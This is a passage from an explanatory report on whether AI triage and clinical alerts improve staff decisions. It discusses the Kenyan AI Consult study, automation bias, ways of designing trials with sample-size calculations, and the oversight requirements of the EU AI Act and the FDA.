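The colours roughly matched physicians' judgement of the treatment. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the final treatment rating was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green, so a green tick was not a reliable sign that the treatment was correct. These percentages are approximate because the physicians often disagreed about what was an error. Judging from the published confidence intervals, yellow ratings were about three times as common as red ones, which would mean that only about a quarter of the treatment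 errors were in visits that ended with a red rating. Penda could make more yellow ratings trigger pop-ups, but officers had already begun to ignore warnings in tests where too many were red.

A correct red warning can still fail if staff don't see it. Early in the study, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after a visit. During that visit, AI Consult had issued several red warnings recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Korom and colleagues could not establish whether the officer had seen them, because the pop-ups did not yet appear reliably.

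### Explanations and confidence displays

An explanation attached to an alert may point staff to something they can check, such as an abnormal test result, which helps them tell true alerts from false ones, or it may just make the software more persuasive. Both effects raise agreement with the algorithm, so a study has to report separately how often people follow right and wrong advice.

An explanation that only makes people more likely to follow advice can improve decisions if the advice is usually right. Suppose it raises the share of advice that people follow from 50% to 70%, whether the advice is right or wrong. Most of the extra advice they follow will be right.

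| | 80 of 100 pieces of advice are right | 14 of 100 alerts are right |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | From 40 to 56 | From 7 to about 10 |
| Wrong advice followed | From 10 to 14 | From 43 to about 60 |

With the accurate adviser, people follow 16 more pieces of right advice and 4 more of wrong advice. With a typical ward alert, they respond to about 3 more true alerts and 17 more false ones. Those extra responses may be worthwhile if staff take a quick look at the patient, but would not be if they give a powerful drug. So evidence that explanations help with an accurate diagnostic assistant doesn't show that they would help with triage alerts.

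In the dermatology experiment, physicians gave up correct answers far more often when they thought a cited source supported the assistant's wrong one, which illustrates the risk that a justification will persuade staff to accept wrong advice. In Kenya, every red warning came with a reason, but officers fully followed only a fifth of them. Neither study compared the same advice with and without its explanation, so they can't show how much the explanation changed the response.

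Displays of confidence have a somewhat better record. In the 2026 trial with deliberate errors in ChatGPT's advice, physicians made better decisions when they saw how ChatGPT had scored on tests and a traffic light based on other models' ratings. The light could help only because the other models detected some of the errors, and it would be green for any error they all missed.

A score by itself offers less protection against wrong predictions. Clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment saw each prediction as a number from 0 to 100 on a coloured bar running from "unlikely" to "likely", but wrong predictions still reduced their accuracy from 62% to 50%. A model can be badly wrong even when its score is close to 0 or 100.

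### Training and coaching

Training did not stop wrong advice from misleading the physicians in Pakistan. The Kenyan programme also trained officers in advance, but the training had little effect on how often they left red warnings unresolved during the first month.

Penda then began coaching officers individually. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool, and managers discussed real cases in which a red warning had improved a patient's care. Every officer with the tool also saw their own rate of visits left in red and how it compared with their colleagues'. Penda asked officers to complete the record during the visit, because some had been writing up prescriptions after the patient had collected the medicine, when a warning came too late.

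The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month and 12.7% after the coaching began. Korom and colleagues present this as evidence for active encouragement, but the difference between the two figures could be due to chance (a comparison based on their confidence intervals gives a P value of about .07). Penda had also sped up the software during the first month, to an average response time of under three seconds. Officers may have heeded more warnings because the warnings arrived in time to act on them.

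Coaching people to clear red ratings also risks teaching them to satisfy the software. An officer can turn a rating green by changing the treatment or by adding a sentence to the notes. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool still found fewer errors, so the officers did more than please the model. But when Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, rate the same kind of records, it found a 21.5% reduction in treatment errors, compared with the physicians' 12.7%. Part of that gap may reflect notes written in a way that language models prefer. (OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were among the authors.)

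The extra attention took time in the earlier study, where officers with AI Consult spent a median of 16.4 minutes on a visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it. A busy emergency department might not be able to spare three more minutes for every patient. In the later trial, however, the median was 11 minutes in both groups. The coaching worked least well for the officers who left the most warnings unresolved. The best tenth of officers reduced their share of visits with unresolved warnings from 20% to almost none, but the share among the worst tenth rose again towards the end of the study.

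## How can an alert's effect on decisions be tested, and what does the law require?

To find out whether an alert changes decisions, researchers have to compare cases in which staff see it with similar cases in which they don't. Tests on old records should come first, because they are cheap and put no patient at risk, but they can't show how staff will respond. A proper trial may have to be very large. Confirming the small improvement seen in Copenhagen would take about 3,480 cardiac arrests. The law requires much less than such a trial. Regulators in the European Union and the United States warn about automation bias, but neither clearly requires proof that staff can detect a wrong alert.

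### Before staff see any alerts

Developers usually start by running the algorithm on past records and comparing its alerts with what happened to the patients. They should also compare the alerts with what staff did at the time, to estimate how many detections the alert could add. The Copenhagen model's sensitivity did not show that dispatchers had already recognised most of the cardiac arrests the model flagged.

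The next step is to run the software in silent mode, on live cases but with its alerts hidden from staff. This tests how it handles late measurements, missing values and overloaded servers. During the Copenhagen trial, the servers processed only three quarters of calls, a fault that a silent period could have exposed beforehand. Silent mode also shows how many alerts each worker would receive.

For planning a trial, the most useful result of running an algorithm in silent mode is how often staff already recognise the cases it flags. In Copenhagen, six months of silent mode would have covered about 245 flagged cardiac arrests, enough to estimate unaided recognition to within about four percentage points. The researchers would probably have seen that the 10-point gain they planned for was unrealistic.

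### Hiding half of the alerts

The most efficient trial design randomises flagged cases. Each time the algorithm flags a case, a computer decides at random whether staff see the alert, as in the Copenhagen trial. The same people handle both groups of cases in the same weeks, so differences in skill, season or staffing are unlikely to explain the result.

Using the same staff in both groups can also make a trial understate an alert's effect, because staff can learn from the alerts they see. After an alert corrects a dispatcher, they may start asking better questions about breathing on every call, including calls with a hidden alert. Suppose dispatchers recognised 88% of flagged arrests before the trial, and during it they recognise 93% with a visible alert and 90.5% with a hidden one. If learning caused the whole rise in the hidden group, the alert has added five percentage points, but the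 difference between the groups is only 2.5. Comparing the hidden group with an earlier period when the alert ran silently might reveal this, though new training or new staff could produce the same rise.

Reliance on the alerts would bias the result in the other direction. If dispatchers are reassured when no alert appears, hiding an alert could make them miss a cardiac arrest they would have recognised without any software. The comparison group would then do worse than an ordinary service, making the alert look better than it is. Researchers can tell staff that the system hides some alerts, but staff may then respond to the absence of an alert differently than they would in normal use.

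This kind of trial also can't measure misses among cases the algorithm never flags, because neither group gets an alert for them. To measure the harm of false alerts, researchers must also track what happens after them.

### Randomising staff or wards

Researchers can instead randomise staff, so that one dispatcher always sees alerts and another never does. Habits formed by using alerts then mostly stay in the group that sees them, and the trial can also compare unflagged cases. But colleagues still talk to each other and may switch groups between studies, as some of the Kenyan clinical officers probably did. Randomising staff suits phone calls and clinic visits better than wards, where several nurses look after the same patient in a day.

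Such a trial needs more cases, because one person's cases tend to turn out alike. Statisticians multiply the sample size by

design effect = 1 + (cases per person − 1) × ICC

The intra-cluster correlation (ICC) measures how alike the outcomes are within one person's cases. It is 0 if they are no more alike than outcomes from different people's cases. With 30 arrests per dispatcher and an assumed ICC of 0.02, the design effect is 1.58, so a trial that would otherwise need 3,480 arrests needs about 5,500.

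Randomising whole wards puts everyone on a team in the same trial arm, which makes sense when a nurse and a doctor must both respond. But wards differ greatly in how ill their patients are. When Arabi and colleagues planned SCREEN, the Saudi trial of sepsis alerts, they estimated an intracluster correlation (ICC) of 0.22 and expected about 1,450 patients per ward. Those figures give a design effect of about 320, so simply comparing some wards with others would have had far too little statistical power with only 45 wards.

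### Introducing the alert ward by ward

A stepped-wedge trial partly solves this by comparing each ward with itself. Every ward starts without the alert, and the wards adopt it in turn, in random order. This suits a hospital that intends to introduce the alert everywhere but can't train all its staff at once. SCREEN's researchers announced only a month in advance which wards would be next.

The weakness is that most patients without the alert are treated early in the trial and most patients with it are treated late. In this invented example, the alert has no effect, but the death rate falls by half a percentage point each period for some other reason.

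| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward A | Hidden, 4.0% | Shown, 3.5% | Shown, 3.0% | Shown, 2.5% |
| Ward B | Hidden, 4.0% | Hidden, 3.5% | Shown, 3.0% | Shown, 2.5% |
| Ward C | Hidden, 4.0% | Hidden, 3.5% | Hidden, 3.0% | Shown, 2.5% |

If the wards are the same size, an average of 3.7% of patients die with the alert hidden and 2.8% with it shown, so a useless alert seems to prevent almost a quarter of deaths. Comparing wards within period 2 or within period 3 shows no difference. The analysis therefore has to separate the effect of the alert from the effect of calendar time, which is hard when conditions change as much as they did during SCREEN. Some wards became intensive-care units and left the trial, and others took COVID-19 patients. Admissions fell by more than half at the peak, so Arabi and colleagues lengthened two periods from two months to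 three.

Staff can carry habits between wards in this design too, especially doctors who cover several wards. SCREEN also began with a sepsis awareness campaign across all five hospitals. If the campaign improved care on wards that had not yet adopted the alert, it would have left less for the alert to improve.

### How many cases a trial needs

For a trial that randomises individual cases, the number needed in each group is approximately

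n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the share of cases that staff recognise without the alert, and p₂ is the share they recognise with it. The 1.96 sets the usual standard for statistical significance. The 0.84 gives the trial 80% power, which is the chance of a significant result if the alert raises recognition from p₁ to p₂.

Copenhagen's dispatchers recognised 90.5% of flagged arrests without the alert and 93.1% with it. To detect a true difference of that size, a trial needs

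n = 7.84 × (0.086 + 0.064) ÷ 0.026² ≈ 1,740 arrests in each group

The Copenhagen trial analysed 654 arrests over 16 months, or about 41 a month. It had only about a 23% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2.6 points. This table shows how the required sample size changes with the size of the improvement and with how well staff perform without the alert.

| Recognition without the alert | Recognition with it | Arrests per group | Time at 41 arrests a month |
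|---|---|---|---|
| 90.5% | 93.1% | 1,740 | 7 years |
| 90.5% | 95.25% (half as many misses) | 460 | 22 months |
| 75% | 81.75% (27% fewer misses) | 580 | 28 months |

The first and last rows assume almost the same relative fall in misses, but a service that misses a quarter of arrests could detect it with a third as many cases. Services that already miss few arrests would have to pool their cases with others.

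Survival is a more important outcome than recognition, but a trial would need far more cases to detect a change in it. Suppose 10% of patients survive, the alert adds 2.6 recognised arrests per 100, and each added recognition raises that patient's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. Overall survival then rises by only 0.26 points, and a trial would need more than 200,000 arrests in each group to detect the difference. For a condition this rare, a trial can reasonably test whether the alert changes decisions and rely on other research to estimate the benefit of acting sooner.

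SCREEN included enough patients to test for an effect on deaths, but its plan also assumed that the effect would be large. Arabi and colleagues expected the alert to halve deaths among flagged patients with sepsis, who they assumed accounted for 90% of deaths among all flagged patients. In earlier records, 18.3% of patients were flagged and 8.16% of those died, so the alert would lower overall mortality by 0.67 percentage points (18.3% × 8.16% × 90% × 50%), from 3.13% to 2.46%. Detecting this fall required 65,250 patients. A smaller benefit could still be worthwhile, but the trial would have been less likely to detect it.

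### What to measure besides accuracy

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Added detection | True cases that staff recognise with alerts shown, minus those they recognise with alerts hidden |
| Compliance with true alerts | Share of true alerts on which staff act, compared with the same kind of case when the alert is hidden |
| Compliance with false alerts | The same comparison for false alerts |
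| Misses when the system is silent | Unflagged true cases that staff miss, compared between staff who have the system and staff who don't |
| Alerts per worker per shift | A count for each person, including alerts from other systems |

Compliance is easy to overestimate without the hidden group. In Copenhagen, dispatchers' recognition rate was 93.1% with the alert and almost as high without it, so little of that rate can be credited to the alert. Counting every full response sent after a false alert as compliance would also overestimate it, because dispatchers would have sent a full response to many of those calls anyway.

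Measuring responses to true and false alerts separately shows whether staff can tell them apart. If a redesigned pop-up raises compliance with true alerts from 50% to 70% and with false ones from 10% to 30%, staff have mostly become more willing to act on any alert. If compliance with true alerts rises by the same amount but compliance with false ones stays at 10%, the redesign has helped staff distinguish between them.

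Even if nurses average three alerts per shift, one nurse may receive 15 because of an unstable patient. Hospitals should therefore look at the workers and shifts with the most alerts as well as the average.

### When a successful alert looks false

Once every nurse sees the alerts, the hospital can no longer observe what would have happened without them. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient never deteriorates, the record looks the same as if the alert had been wrong.

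In the ward example from the beginning, the score flags 16 patients who would deteriorate without intervention and 98 who wouldn't, and misses 4 who would. If staff prevent 8 of the 16 deteriorations, the record shows only 8 true alerts out of 114, so the PPV appears to be 7% instead of 14%. Sensitivity appears to fall from 80% to 67% (8 of 12 recorded deteriorations). A manager might switch off an alert that is preventing half of the deteriorations it predicts. If developers retrain the algorithm on these records, it may learn that the warning signs are harmless.

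An alert can also inflate its own measured accuracy. Many ward scores count a transfer to intensive care as deterioration. If the alert leads doctors to transfer 10 of the 98 stable patients as a precaution, and nobody else's outcome changes, the recorded PPV rises to 23%. The measured accuracy of a child-protection score that predicts removal from home could rise in the same way if the score makes workers more likely to remove a child.

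Cardiac arrest calls largely avoid both problems, because the patient's heart has already stopped when the alert fires and a later diagnosis can confirm it. For predictions, a hospital could keep hiding a small random share of alerts. In the ward example, hiding 5% would withhold alerts for about 290 deteriorating patients a year per 1,000 beds. If nurses spot three in four of those patients unaided, they would miss about 70. Hiding only alerts just above the threshold would be less risky, but the results might not apply to sicker patients. Doctors who don't know whether an alert fired could also review a sample of records, but they would still have to guess what would have happened without treatment.

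### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places the heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III, which lists many of these uses, includes systems that evaluate and classify emergency calls, set dispatch priorities, or triage emergency patients (artificialintelligenceact.eu). An alert like Copenhagen's would fit this description. The entry does not mention child-protection hotlines, so to be covered by Annex III, their tools would have to count as emergency-call systems or fall under another entry.

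These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The law itself, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the need for changes partly to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

Software that counts as a medical device may have until 2 August 2028 to comply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives that date for AI in regulated products. *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes draft guidelines that would put some emergency triage systems in this category. A ward sepsis alert could also be high-risk as AI in a regulated product, even though Annex III doesn't list it. In practice, the category covers most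 devices that need approval from an independent assessor. A separate proposal would move the AI requirements for medical devices into the device rules.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, interpret their output correctly and disregard it. The design must also enable those people to remain aware of automation bias. The article names automation bias but not alert fatigue, which is the more likely problem when most alerts are false.

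### What the FDA changed in 2026

In the United States, software that supports clinical decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions that Congress set in 2016. One is that health professionals must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendation itself. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains the agency's interpretation and defines automation bias to include both commission and omission errors.

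The FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets this condition, because staff are unlikely to have time for an independent review. It also says urgency increases automation bias, citing a single 2004 conference paper. Experiments on time pressure have had mixed results, and busy staff may dismiss an alert instead of following it. But the FDA's conclusion doesn't depend on which error they make, since a nurse without time to check an alert can't review its basis.

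The 2022 guidance placed the test for time-critical decisions under another of the four conditions, the condition that software should support a professional's judgement and not replace it (*FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022)). The FDA moved the test in January 2026. It also announced that it would not enforce the device rules for software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This policy can cover software that gives a single risk score.

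The revision changes little for the alerts that matter most in triage. In FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), the transcript of a public briefing in March, officials confirmed that software that alerts staff to sepsis or stroke is still a device, as is software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn of deterioration. They added that neither an alert nor an acute-care setting automatically makes software a device, because classification depends partly on how much time staff have. Drug-interaction warnings, most of which clinicians override, can remain outside the device rules if staff can review the basis for them.

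### Must anyone prove that staff can detect a wrong alert?

Article 14 neither limits how often staff may follow wrong output nor requires a trial to measure how often they do. The Act does require providers to test high-risk systems against suitable measures chosen in advance. A regulator could interpret this to include how staff respond to errors, and the unfinished technical standards might require it. For now, though, a provider could plausibly argue that clear instructions, training and a way to override the alert are enough. The Omnibus also weakened a related duty on training, so organisations must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

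The FDA's guidance is no stricter on this point. It states that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases to show that professionals can review a recommendation independently. Asked at the briefing what testing would be adequate, FDA official Aneesh Deoras said the agency had no specific recommendations but might request such evidence. This concerns software that developers want to keep outside the device rules. If a sepsis alert is a device, FDA reviewers could ask for evidence under other requirements, which the guidance does not cover.

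Both sets of rules focus on whether people have the means to catch an error, but people who have the means may still miss it. The students in the flight-simulator experiment followed most of the aid's wrong prompts, even though they could have checked their gauges. A developer could test whether staff catch the software's errors by running simulated shifts with some false alerts and some missing ones, and comparing staff who have the software with staff who don't. The trial in Pakistan needed only 44 physicians to detect a large effect of wrong advice, but ruling out a small effect would take many more.
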